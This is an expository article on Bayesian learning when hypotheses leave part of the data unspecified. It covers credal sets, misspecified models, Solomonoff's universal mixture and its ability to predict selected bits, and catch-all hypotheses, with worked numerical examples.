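# Bayesian updating with incomplete hypotheses

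## Hypotheses that leave part of the data unspecified

Bayesian updating is the standard method for revising degrees of belief as evidence comes in. It starts with a probability for each hypothesis on a list, and each observation shifts probability towards the hypotheses under which that observation was likely. The method works only if every hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that might appear in the data, and many useful hypotheses do not. For example, a tide table predicts the height of the water at noon but not the wind, while a ship's log records both. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have developed several ways of learning with such incomplete hypotheses, and they disagree about which to use.

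In symbols, let H be a hypothesis and E the data. The probability of H before the data is its prior, P(H). The probability that H gives to the data is its likelihood, P(E | H). Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here P(E) is the average of the likelihoods of all the hypotheses on the list, weighted by their priors. Conditioning on E means replacing the prior P(H) with the posterior P(H | E). When we compare two hypotheses, P(E) cancels, so the ratio of their posteriors equals the ratio of their priors multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is the likelihood of the first divided by the likelihood of the second. The data enter only through the likelihoods, so the rule cannot be applied to a hypothesis that has no likelihood.

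Supplying all these numbers is hard even in ordinary statistics. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) holds that people can accurately state broad structural judgements and a few probabilities, but that nobody can state the infinitely many probabilities in a full prior in the time a real problem allows. An incomplete hypothesis states only the structural judgement.

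### Sets of distributions

In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) formally defines an incomplete hypothesis as a convex set of probability distributions over the whole sequence of observations. The set contains every distribution that has the stated feature. "Convex" means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. This is reasonable because if two processes both have the feature, so does a process that tosses a coin at the start to decide which of the two to run. Each distribution in the set is a completion of the hypothesis, and an ordinary, complete hypothesis is a set with one member.

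The hypothesis assigns no weights to the members. It gives probabilities to some things and leaves the rest to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty without probabilities. Kosoy describes an incomplete model as a hybrid of probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty.

The same kind of object can also represent a person's beliefs. It is then usually called a credal set, which is a nonempty convex set of distributions that is also closed, meaning that it contains its own limits. An event then has a lower and an upper probability rather than a single probability. These are the smallest and largest probabilities of the event under any distribution in the set. Similarly, the lower expectation of a quantity, such as the payoff of a bet, is its smallest expected value under any distribution in the set.

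In one example, each even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the odd-numbered bits may be anything. They could come from fair coin flips, the text of a novel in binary, or an opponent. The event "bit 2 equals bit 1" has lower probability 1, since every completion makes it certain. The event "bit 1 is a one" has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1.

Lower expectations contain more information than these intervals do. Suppose one ticket pays a pound if bit 1 is a one, and another pays a pound if bit 2 is a zero. Each ticket has a lower expectation of zero, because some completion makes it worthless. Together they always pay exactly one pound, because the two bits agree, so the lower expectation of the pair is a pound. Unlike an ordinary expectation, then, the lower expectation of a sum can be greater than the sum of the lower expectations.

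### A Bayes factor with no value

Suppose we observe twenty bits in ten pairs, and the two bits in each pair match. The rival hypothesis is a fair coin, under which the bits are independent flips and the data have probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Under the repeated-bits hypothesis, each even-numbered bit has probability 1 given the bit before it, so the probability of the data is whatever the completion gives to the ten odd-numbered bits, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

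| Hypothesis | Probability of the 20 bits | Bayes factor against the coin | Posterior, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 2⁻²⁰ | 1 | – |
| Repeated bits, odd bits fair | 2⁻¹⁰ | 1,024 | 0.999 |
| Repeated bits, odd bits certain to be those observed | 1 | 1,048,576 | 0.999999 |
| Repeated bits, some odd bit certain to differ from the one observed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The factor of 1,024 in the second row depends on one particular completion, and the hypothesis gives no reason to choose that completion over others. The figure intuitively seems about right because the hypothesis made ten predictions that the coin would have matched only half the time, and all ten came true.

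Using only one end of the range does not reward correct predictions. Under the repeated-bits hypothesis, the lower probability of the data is 0 after the first bit and stays 0. The upper probability is 1 as long as the pairs match, but it is also 1 under the empty hypothesis, which allows every distribution. Ten correct predictions would therefore give the repeated-bits hypothesis no advantage over a hypothesis that predicts nothing. If a pair fails to match, every completion gives the data probability 0, so the hypothesis is refuted whichever probability in the range is used.

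Kosoy gives two further examples of incomplete hypotheses, which work differently from the repeated-bits hypothesis. In the first, the symbols are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the hypothesis is that the next symbol is odd. This predicts one property of the symbol at every step, whereas the repeated-bits hypothesis makes predictions only at alternate steps. In the second, there are three symbols, and each has probability at least 0.1 every time. This covers any process observed through a noisy sensor that outputs a random symbol three times in ten. Each symbol then has a probability between 0.1 and 0.8, so a given string of ten has a probability between 10⁻¹⁰ and about 0.107. Against a rival hypothesis that gives each symbol probability 1/3, the Bayes factor is between about 0.000006 and 6,340. No finite string can refute the sensor hypothesis outright, and a string of ten cannot even show which hypothesis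 the evidence favours, because the range always includes 1.

Besides the missing likelihood, a second obstacle is that incomplete hypotheses overlap, while Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among mutually exclusive hypotheses. For example, "each even-numbered bit repeats the one before" and "the odd-numbered bits are fair flips" can both be true of a single process, so raising the probability of one need not lower the probability of the other. A prior over a list of such hypotheses therefore does not have its usual meaning.

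### What a true hypothesis on the list buys

Learners cannot do without incomplete hypotheses, but complete ones are desirable because they come with a strong guarantee. A learning problem is *realizable* when the true process is among the learner's hypotheses. If the hypotheses are countable and the true process has a positive prior probability, however small, the prior contains "a grain of truth".

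The guarantee is a theorem on the merging of opinions that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Let Q be the true process and P the learner's overall distribution, the average of the hypotheses weighted by their priors. Suppose that every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q (Q is "absolutely continuous" with respect to P). Then, with Q-probability 1, the learner's forecasts come to agree with those of someone who knew Q all along. They agree in total variation, meaning that the largest gap between the two forecasts, over all events in the entire future, tends to 0. The condition holds if the prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that Q has some positive prior weight w, because P(A) is then at least w × Q(A) for every event A.

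QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out the proof, which uses the ratio of the probability Q assigns to the data so far to the probability P assigns to them. Under P, the expected next value of this ratio equals its present value, and any nonnegative sequence with that property converges. If Q is true, the limit is positive. Each new observation multiplies the ratio by Q's probability for that observation divided by P's, so once the ratio barely changes, Q and P must be assigning nearly the same probabilities to the observations that occur. The rest of the proof extends this result from the next observation to the whole future.

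Absolute continuity is nearly indispensable. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that if P gives every finite string a positive probability and its forecasts merge with Q's, then Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P. The condition also covers fewer cases than it seems to. QuantEcon points out that the theorem doesn't apply to a learner with a smooth prior over all possible biases of a coin when the coin has one fixed bias, say 0.65, because the prior gives probability 0 to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65, which has probability 1 under the true process. The forecasts still converge, but because of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which describes the shape of posteriors in large samples.

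Stewart and Nielsen (2018), in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, note that Bayesians appeal to merging when critics complain that priors are subjective. The argument is that people whose priors differ, but not too much, will end in agreement if they see the same evidence. It works only when the priors meet that condition.

### When the truth is not on the list

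A model is misspecified when no hypothesis in it is the true process. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what then becomes of the posterior. Under certain conditions, it ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. As Jewson puts the result in modern terms, Bayesian inference learns the hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and a hypothesis q this is

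D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

the average, under the truth, of the logarithm of how much more probable the truth makes an observation than the hypothesis does. It is zero only when the two coincide. The reason why it governs the posterior is the law of large numbers. Over many independent observations, the average log-likelihood advantage of hypothesis A over hypothesis B tends to D(p‖B) − D(p‖A). If A is closer by an amount c, the odds in its favour grow roughly like eᶜⁿ after n observations.

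The closest hypothesis on the list may still be a poor one. Suppose a learner who considers only coins of unknown bias sees the repeated bits, with fair odd-numbered bits. If each pair counts as one observation, the closest coin is the fair one, and the posterior settles on it. The learner keeps giving each even-numbered bit a probability of one half of being 1, although the bit before it has already determined its value. More data will not help. Jewson remarks that the effect of misspecification, unlike the influence of a prior, generally does not fade as the sample grows.

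Berk also found that several hypotheses can be equally close to the truth, and that the posterior need not converge to anything. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give a simple case. The learner considers only two coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, but the real coin is fair, so both hypotheses are equally wrong. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four and every tail divides them by four, so the log odds follow a random walk. They calculate that at any sample size there is a chance of at least 0.32 that one of the two hypotheses has a negligible posterior probability, which after 10,000 flips means about 2⁻⁵⁰ or less. The learner is then almost certain of one false hypothesis and, because the walk keeps returning to zero, will eventually become almost certain of the other.

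If the true bias is 0.6, the posterior settles on 0.8, the better of the two hypotheses, but slowly. After 50 flips, it still has about a one in ten chance of favouring 0.2. If the true bias were 0.8, that chance would be two in 100,000.

Updating may also fail to reach the closest hypothesis. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that the posterior concentrates near it under conditions on the size of the model and the spread of the prior. Grünwald and van Ommen simulated a fairly ordinary regression problem, misspecified only in its assumption that the noise is equally large everywhere. They found that the posterior moved towards increasingly complicated models and predicted badly, although the best available model was simple and had a substantial prior probability. They leave open how often real data behave this way.

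Berk's analysis assumes that the true distribution does not change. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an essay that introduces Kosoy's later theory of learning, gives an example where this assumption fails. The learner again supposes a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at the start. After h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is then (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If heads and tails strictly alternate, this probability tends to one half, a tolerable approximation. If the sequence instead comes in runs of doubling length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on), the probability of heads is exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads, just as a longer run of tails begins, and close to 1/3 at the end of every run of tails. It swings between these values for ever, and for roughly the first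 third of each long run the rule gives the higher probability to the side that is not coming up.

A simple incomplete hypothesis would do far better here. The runs begin at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the hypothesis can be that every bit outside those positions repeats the one before it. This leaves the bits at the powers of two unspecified, but there are only twenty of them among the first million.

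### Why complete hypotheses are often out of reach

Kosoy argues that giving the learner a longer list of hypotheses would not solve this problem, because realizability normally requires the environment to be simpler than its observer. A forecaster that conditions on a list of hypotheses has to compute what each one predicts, so it needs more computation than any of them. The list will therefore not include a world that contains the forecaster along with much else.

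The difficulty is greater when an agent must model other agents. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses the term irreflexivity for the fact that an agent cannot hold a hypothesis more complex than itself, and applies it to two agents who try to model each other. If Omega models Bob perfectly, Bob cannot model Omega perfectly, because a complete model of Omega would contain a complete model of Bob himself. At least one of them must therefore use a partial description.

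A reader of the essay objected that learning does not always require the learner to simulate the hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function takes a graph and returns either the size of its largest clique (a group of points all joined to one another) or the size of its largest independent set (a group with no two joined). Both are intractable to compute in general. But a learner who may choose the graph can identify the function with one query, using a graph of n points all joined to one another, where the largest clique has size n and the largest independent set has size 1. Kosoy accepted the example but thought it mostly irrelevant. Kosoy replied that, outside contrived cases, a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn rarely contains ones that are infeasible to evaluate, and that it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a learnable class containing an exact description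 of the universe. The objection does show that a hypothesis can be learnable even when it is intractable to compute. It does not refute the practical claim, because the learner in the example already knew that the true function was one of two.

The opposite approach is to assume nothing about the source of the data. The goal in this unrealizable setting is to guarantee that, for every possible sequence, even one an adversary chooses, the learner's forecasts will in the long run be about as good as those of any hypothesis on the list. Such guarantees exist, but Kosoy notes that they usually cover only short-term forecasts, whereas a Bayesian who has learned a true hypothesis can rely on it arbitrarily far ahead.

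Incomplete hypotheses belong between these two settings. The problem is realizable to the extent that the true process must have the features described by some hypothesis on the list. An adversary may pick any process with those features, and in the repeated-bits example may even look at the learner's forecasts before choosing each odd-numbered bit. Kosoy proves that for any countable list there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every incomplete hypothesis that is true of the process, in a weaker sense of convergence than Blackwell and Dubins's. In the example, the forecaster comes to expect a match in the next pair and in any pair a fixed distance ahead, but the theorem gives no guarantee about the odd-numbered bits.

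## Filling the gaps with a prior

An orthodox Bayesian can reply that an incomplete hypothesis is only an unfinished one. On this view it is an ordinary hypothesis whose author has not yet written down a prior over its completions. "This coin is biased" gives no probability for a run of heads either, since it leaves the size of the bias open, and nobody concludes that Bayes' rule has broken down. A statistician puts a prior on the bias and averages over it. In the same way, if π(q) is the prior weight of a completion q, the missing likelihood is

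P(E | H) = Σ π(q) × q(E),

with an integral in place of the sum if there are too many completions to list.

This reply is stronger than it looks because the set of completions is convex, meaning that an average of completions is itself a completion. The prior therefore selects one member of the set, and a learner who adopts it still accepts everything that follows from the hypothesis. The learner also gets a single overall distribution, to which the merging theorem and the rest of the standard theory apply. The orthodox Bayesian can also argue that someone who has to bet on whether the next odd-numbered bit is 0 or 1 acts as though it had some probability, and so had a prior over completions all along.

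### Choosing a completion

One option for the prior is to treat the odd-numbered bits as flips of a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. A particular string of ten odd-numbered bits with h ones then has probability 1/(11 × C(10, h)), where C(10, h) is the number of ways to place h ones in ten positions.

Another option is the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the completion with the largest entropy, −Σ p(x) log p(x). Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Ten matching pairs can form 2¹⁰ different strings, and the maximum-entropy completion makes them all equally probable, so the odd-numbered bits become fair coin flips.

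The table shows the results of applying both recipes to the ten matching pairs, with the fair coin as the rival and even prior odds. It also includes a completion for someone confident that odd-numbered bits are nearly always ones.

| Completion for the odd-numbered bits | Bayes factor if five of the ten are ones | Posterior | Bayes factor if all ten are ones | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy (fair flips) | 1,024 | 0.999 | 1,024 | 0.999 |
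| Coin of unknown bias | 378 | 0.997 | 95,325 | 0.99999 |
| Each a one with probability 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.20 | about 628,000 | 0.999998 |

All ten pairs match in every cell, so the differences come entirely from the odd-numbered bits, which the repeated-bits hypothesis doesn't predict. In the bottom row, with five ones, the posterior falls from 0.5 to 0.2 although every prediction was correct. With one pair of ones and one pair of zeros, the two matches multiply the odds by 4, but the odd-numbered bits multiply them by 1.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the odds shrink to 0.76 of what they were. After a hundred matching pairs with fifty ones among the odd-numbered bits, the Bayes factor is about one in 900,000, and the learner nearly rejects a true pattern because of a bad guess about the odd-numbered bits.

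A broader prior protects against this. If fair flips have weight w among the completions, the data are at least w times as probable as they would be under fair flips alone, so after n matching pairs the Bayes factor is at least w × 2ⁿ. Even with a weight of one in a thousand, the learner needs only about ten extra pairs. This is the best reason to think the choice of completion doesn't matter much, provided that the prior includes every sensible completion.

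Maximum entropy offers no such protection, although it produces the intuitive factor of 1,024. It treats the odd-numbered bits as independent fair flips, so after a thousand ones in a row it still gives a probability of one half that the next is also a one. It can also make a hypothesis indistinguishable from its rival. The maximum-entropy completion of the noisy-sensor hypothesis gives each symbol a probability of 1/3, exactly as its rival does, so the Bayes factor is 1 whatever the data.

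The answer also depends on how one lists the possibilities. If the next symbol must be odd, 1 and 3 each get probability 1/2. But if the 3s come in two typefaces and one lists them separately, 1 gets only 1/3. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) counts extending equal treatment from finite to infinite lists among the problems that deserve more work, because in many infinite cases the classical methods give "distributions" that do not add up to 1.

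A smooth prior also creates what Hutter calls the "zero prior problem", because it gives probability zero to any exact value. Suppose a learner has such a prior over the chance that an even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. If every such bit does repeat, the learner will come to predict the matches, but it can never accept the hypothesis that they are certain.

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, call the choice of prior a key sticking point of Bayesian analysis. They observe that prior knowledge should be stated without reference to the measurement model, but almost all common methods for choosing a prior implicitly assume some likelihood. This is awkward for an incomplete hypothesis, because the method is supposed to supply the likelihood of the open part.

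### When the open part cancels

Often nobody needs a completion at all. Split the data into a part x that the hypotheses leave open and a part y that they predict given x. Then

P(x, y | H) = P(x | H) × P(y | x, H).

If P(x | H) is the same for every hypothesis on the list, it cancels from every Bayes factor, so its value does not matter. In regression, for example, rival formulas for predicting children's heights from their parents' heights do not specify how the parents' heights are distributed, and a statistician can compare the formulas without knowing that distribution. The term cancels only if the way the inputs arose has no bearing on which formula is right. It would not cancel if, say, the researchers had recruited parents because their children were tall.

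One such rival to the repeated-bits hypothesis is that even-numbered bits are fair flips while odd-numbered bits may be anything. If both hypotheses use the same completion for the odd-numbered bits, ten matches give a Bayes factor of exactly 1,024, whatever that completion is. So the intuitive figure is right for this rival. The fair-coin hypothesis is a different rival because it also assigns probabilities to the odd-numbered bits.

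The statistician David Cox extended the idea in the 1970s in his work on survival times. In his model, each patient's hazard (the momentary risk of death) is a baseline multiplied by a factor for treatment. The baseline is the same for all patients and can vary over time in any way. For each death, his partial likelihood uses only which patient died, out of those still alive just before the death. The baseline multiplies every patient's hazard equally, so it cancels.

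Suppose there are three patients, one of them treated, and the two untreated patients die first. If treatment halves the hazard, the probability that the first death would be that patient's rather than another's is 1/(1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.4, and for the second death it is 1/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67. If treatment does nothing, the probabilities are 1/3 and 1/2. The order of deaths therefore favours the hypothesis that treatment halves the hazard by a factor of 1.6. Cox argued that the times between deaths add nothing, because the baseline hazard could have been zero in those intervals. A Bayesian with a definite prior over baselines would learn something from the times, so Cox's method loses a little evidence by leaving the baseline unspecified.

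Cancellation fails when the hypotheses leave different parts open. Let A be the repeated-bits hypothesis, and let B be the hypothesis that the odd-numbered bits alternate between one and zero, with the even-numbered bits left open. Both fit the data 11 00 11 00 and so on for ten pairs. The likelihood of each hypothesis is the probability its completion gives to the bits it leaves open, which are the odd-numbered bits for A and the even-numbered bits for B, so the likelihoods have no common factor to cancel. If both completions use fair flips, the Bayes factor is 1. If A's completion uses fair flips but B's makes each even-numbered bit repeat the one before it, the Bayes factor is 1,024 in favour of B.

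Scoring each hypothesis by multiplying only the probabilities it assigns to the bits it predicts unfairly favors hypotheses that make few predictions. A hypothesis that makes ten predictions at probability 0.9, all correct, scores 0.35, while one that predicts nothing scores 1. Specialist methods avoid this by comparing a hypothesis with the others only in the rounds where it makes a prediction.

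A and B are compatible, so an orthodox Bayesian would divide the prior among four possibilities (both patterns hold, only A, only B, neither) and complete each one. With thirty such patterns, there are more than a billion combinations. The Bayesian may prefer to use one mixture broad enough to contain all of them rather than write them out.

### A mixture of everything computable

Ray Solomonoff proposed such a mixture in the 1960s. Take a universal computer that reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output one bit at a time without ever erasing anything. Feed it fair coin flips as the program. Solomonoff's M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

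M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

A ten-bit program contributes 1/1,024, so strings with short programs get high probabilities. Hutter notes that M is also a Bayesian mixture. It averages over a very large class of processes, including all the computable probability distributions. It weights each process ν by 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest description of ν.

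Strictly, M is not a probability distribution. Some programs stop, or run for ever without writing another bit, so M(x) is greater than M(x0) + M(x1), where x0 and x1 are x followed by a zero and by a one. A function for which M(x) ≥ M(x0) + M(x1) always holds is a semimeasure. Leaving out the programs that dry up is impossible, since no algorithm can identify them all. Solomonoff's remedy was to rescale the two predictions so that they add up to 1:

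M_norm(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), for b = 0 or 1.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the probability lost at each step can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, a process that writes nothing with probability 1/2 and otherwise writes fair flips gives probability 1/4 to a first bit of one and 1/4 to a first bit of zero. Read literally, this means the sequence has a 1/2 chance of never starting. Normalisation gives each bit probability 1/2. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the missing half can also represent ignorance, so that the probability of a one lies anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. The semimeasure then represents a credal set, which contains every distribution that gives each event at least the probability the semimeasure does.

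They know of no strong argument for the literal reading, and no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability. The choice does not always matter. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation after a program stops producing output gives zero reward, so the lower expectation of total reward equals the expectation under the assumption that the sequence really ends.

So even the broadest orthodox mixture contains hypotheses that stop predicting, and normalisation is one way to fill their gaps. But these gaps are of a limited kind, because a program that stops writing never resumes. The repeated-bits hypothesis cannot be written as a semimeasure. Its lower probability for either value of the first bit is zero, and a semimeasure that assigns zero to both values must also assign zero to every longer string, so it cannot predict the second bit.

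### Whether the mixture finds partial patterns

Solomonoff proved that if a computable distribution generates the data, M's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The reason is simple when the whole sequence is computable. If a self-delimiting program of k bits (one that marks its own end) outputs the sequence, M gives every initial segment a probability of at least about 2⁻ᵏ. This probability is the product of the probabilities M gave each successive bit that occurred, so those probabilities cannot often fall far short of 1. The shortfalls add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant.

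This argument doesn't cover a sequence in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The product then includes the odd-numbered bits and goes to zero, so it doesn't limit the errors at the even-numbered ones. The mixture contains a program that reads coin flips and writes each one twice, which is the maximum-entropy completion. But it also contains programs that match the actual sequence up to some point and then break the pattern, and these might keep enough weight to make the predictions inaccurate. Hutter remarked that any child would soon predict the even-numbered bits, and he listed the case as an open problem in 2009.

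Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) solved this problem in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. They considered a computable predictor that reads the sequence so far and either names the next bit or abstains. They proved that if the predictor names a bit infinitely often and is always right when it does, then M_norm's probability for the correct bit tends to 1 at those positions, whatever the other bits are.

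Their proof compares M with a second quantity, m(x), which is the probability that random coin flips make a computer print exactly x and then halt. Since the predictor is computable, one can monitor any program's output and stop it at the first wrong bit. If a program's output follows the true sequence until a wrong bit at position n, this converts it into a program that prints the string ending in that bit and halts. For such strings, M is therefore at most a constant times m. Correcting the last bit changes m by only a constant factor, so M_norm's probability for the wrong bit is at most a constant times m(x)/M(x), where x is the true sequence through position n.

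Finally, this ratio tends to zero along every infinite sequence. Intuitively, a program that halts exactly at position n must contain a description of n, which a program that continues past n does not need. By an inequality in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), this adds at most about the number of bits needed to describe the length of x, so the ratio can fall only a little faster than 1/n.

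Lattimore and colleagues took the result that the ratios converge to zero from an unpublished note by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky. Andreev and Kumok, who had a copy of the note, restated the result in *The sum $2^{KM(x)-K(x)}$ over all prefixes x of some binary sequence* (2014). They showed that the sum of the ratios along a sequence can still be infinite.

Without normalisation, the convergence can fail. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which every bit appears twice in a row, yet M's probability for the even-numbered bits does not tend to 1. For a fixed n, they first build a string z step by step. Whenever M is found to give more than 2⁻ⁿ to z followed by some bit, they append the opposite bit to z. This must stop, because each step uses up at least 2⁻ⁿ of probability. At that point M gives at most 2¹⁻ⁿ to all continuations of z together. M(z) itself is much larger, because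 the procedure is a short description of z given n. Nearly all of M's probability at z therefore comes from programs that write nothing more. Joining such strings for increasing n and writing every bit twice gives the sequence.

M still picks the right bit even where it does not approach certainty, because by the positive theorem the correct bit ends up with far more of M's remaining probability than the wrong one. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, add that the failure to approach certainty depends on the exact definition of M, and they believe it affects some universal mixtures but not all.

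### How fast the errors shrink

Bauwens and Kuznetsov also give rates of convergence. The error at a position is the probability that the normalised mixture gives to the wrong bit. They show that the sum of the errors at the positions a pattern determines can be unbounded. Even for a pattern as simple as "every even-numbered bit is zero", there are arbitrarily long strings that obey the pattern and on which these errors sum to at least the order of log N/(log log N)², where N is the string's length. The sum grows slowly, since for a pattern with a program of k bits it is at most of the order of k² 2ᵏ (log N)² (log log N)² over the first N positions.

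The sum of the squared errors is bounded, even if the sum of the errors is not. For example, the errors 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have an unbounded sum, but their squares add up to about 1.64. Because the sum of squares is bounded, the errors must converge to zero, so the new proof establishes convergence without the unpublished note.

It uses a game between two players. Alice places weights on strings, up to a total of 1, which stand for M's probabilities for violations of the pattern. Bob sends at most one unit of flow from the empty string down through its continuations. He wants the weights to be small relative to the flow. For a fixed number C, whenever some path contains C strings at which the weight exceeds 1/C of the flow, Bob sends just enough extra flow to the deepest of them to bring one string back to the limit. An extra flow of δ passes through all C strings and reduces the excess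 weight by δ/C at each, and so by δ in total. Alice can create at most one unit of excess, so Bob never needs more than one unit of flow.

Bob's flow is a semimeasure that a program can approximate, so the mixture contains it, but with a weight of only about 2⁻ᵏ. Because this weight is so small, the bound on the sum of the squared errors is exponential, on the order of k⁴ 2²ᵏ. For a 100-bit pattern the bound is more than 2²⁰⁰, whereas the plain errors on a fully computable sequence with a 100-bit program add up to about 69 plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a polynomial bound holds for patterns in general.

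In classification, the learner receives items one by one and predicts a yes-or-no label for each before seeing the label. The items can come from any source and in any order. For example, a simple rule separates black-and-white films from colour films, but any realistic probability distribution over films would be enormously complex. If a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of the squared errors is at most of order k³ (log k)⁴, with a constant that depends on the time limit. The proof avoids a factor exponential in k by starting with 2ᵏ candidate rules and following the majority of those that remain. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half the remaining candidates are eliminated, so the proof needs only k groups of predictions instead of 2ᵏ separate rules.

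The plain errors can still have an unbounded sum in classification, even when the correct label is always zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov compare this with a mixture that takes the items as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. Its errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, the same bound as for a fully computable sequence. The items contribute a factor of 1 to the product of predictions, just as the inputs cancel in regression. Here, filling in the open part is worse than leaving it open. But to use this mixture, the learner has to know in advance which bits are items and which are labels, which isn't necessary with M.

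These theorems give the orthodox view its best support. The normalised mixture eventually finds every computable pattern without being given the patterns or the bits they determine, even if the true process is not in the mixture. But no computer can run it. A program can approximate M's predictions ever more closely but cannot determine how close it is. A mixture that a computer can run contains far fewer hypotheses, and the theorems do not extend to it. For example, the learner who considered only coins of unknown bias was also using a mixture but never detected the repetition.

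The theorems also apply only to patterns that determine their bits with certainty. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether M_norm learns a pattern that fixes only probabilities, such as one in which each even-numbered bit repeats the previous bit with probability 0.9, and they expected the answer to need a different approach. The bounds of Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not cover such patterns either, so neither result applies to the noisy-sensor hypothesis, which never rules out any symbol.

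## Reserving probability for theories not yet formulated

Any mixture a computer can run leaves out some hypotheses, as does any list a scientist can write down. A cautious learner can allow for this by adding the hypothesis that everything on the list is false. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists choosing between a particle theory and a wave theory of light. The two theories could not both be true, but they could both be false, so applying Bayes' rule requires a third hypothesis to cover that case. Salmon calls this the catch-all hypothesis, a name he credits to the philosopher Abner Shimony.

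The catch-all is the extreme case of an incomplete hypothesis because it predicts nothing, whereas the repeated-bits hypothesis at least predicts every second bit. A learner can give the catch-all a prior, perhaps from a rough idea of how often such lists have omitted the true theory, but like other incomplete hypotheses it has no likelihood. Getting one from a prior over completions would mean giving weights to theories that nobody has thought of. Strictly, the catch-all is not even a convex set, because two unlisted distributions can average to a listed one. For example, the fair coin is the average of "heads first, then fair flips" and "tails first, then fair flips".

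Shimony introduced the catch-all in his 1970 essay *Scientific Inference* to leave room for hypotheses not yet proposed, and he thought it should have no numerical prior. The essay's main principle, the "tempering condition", requires that every seriously proposed hypothesis get a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance. Paul Teller objected that Shimony had never fully defined "seriously proposed". In *Vindication*, Shimony replied that a precise definition would be arbitrary, but that having none would leave too much to subjective judgement. He suggested that a serious proposal is one made in circumstances that have produced good hypotheses in the past.

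### How a new theory gets its probability

In standard Bayesianism, a theory that is not on the list has probability zero, and no data can raise it. In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) developed Shimony's idea into open-minded Bayesianism, a procedure for admitting new theories. They start with the set of all probability distributions over the possible data. Each explicit hypothesis is a subset, and the catch-all is the rest.

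In one example, a food inspector tests dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five dishes she tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ if the kitchen takes the precautions and 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 if it doesn't.

Let τ be the prior of the catch-all and x the unknown probability that it gives to the five positives. If the two explicit hypotheses share the rest of the prior equally, then

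P(unclean | E) = ½(1 − τ) × 0.00032 / [½(1 − τ) × (0.00032 + 10⁻¹⁰) + τx].

Wenmackers and Romeijn assign no values to τ or x. Even if the inspector set τ at 0.2, the posterior probability that the kitchen is unclean could be anything from 0.0006 (if x is 1) to 0.9999997 (if x is 0). But τ and x cancel out of the ratio of the two posteriors, so she can still calculate that an unclean kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one. She can also say that if one of her two hypotheses is true, the kitchen is almost certainly unclean. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using only such conditional probabilities between theory changes and not mentioning the catch-all.

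Five positives were very improbable under both hypotheses, so the inspector thinks of a third: the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive. She divides the catch-all's prior, τ, into p for the new theory and a remainder of τ − p, then calculates the posteriors as though the new theory had been on the list from the start. The table shows the result when τ is 0.2 and p is 0.01.

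| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of five positives | Posterior with two theories | Posterior with three theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean kitchen | 0.4 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Unclean kitchen | 0.4 | 0.00032 | 0.9999997 | 0.013 |
| Contaminated strips | 0.01 | 1 | – | 0.987 |
| Catch-all (remainder) | 0.19 | unknown | – | – |

Contamination is now 78 times as probable as an unclean kitchen, although its prior was one-fortieth as large. With equal priors, as in Wenmackers and Romeijn's own calculation, it would be 3,125 times as probable.

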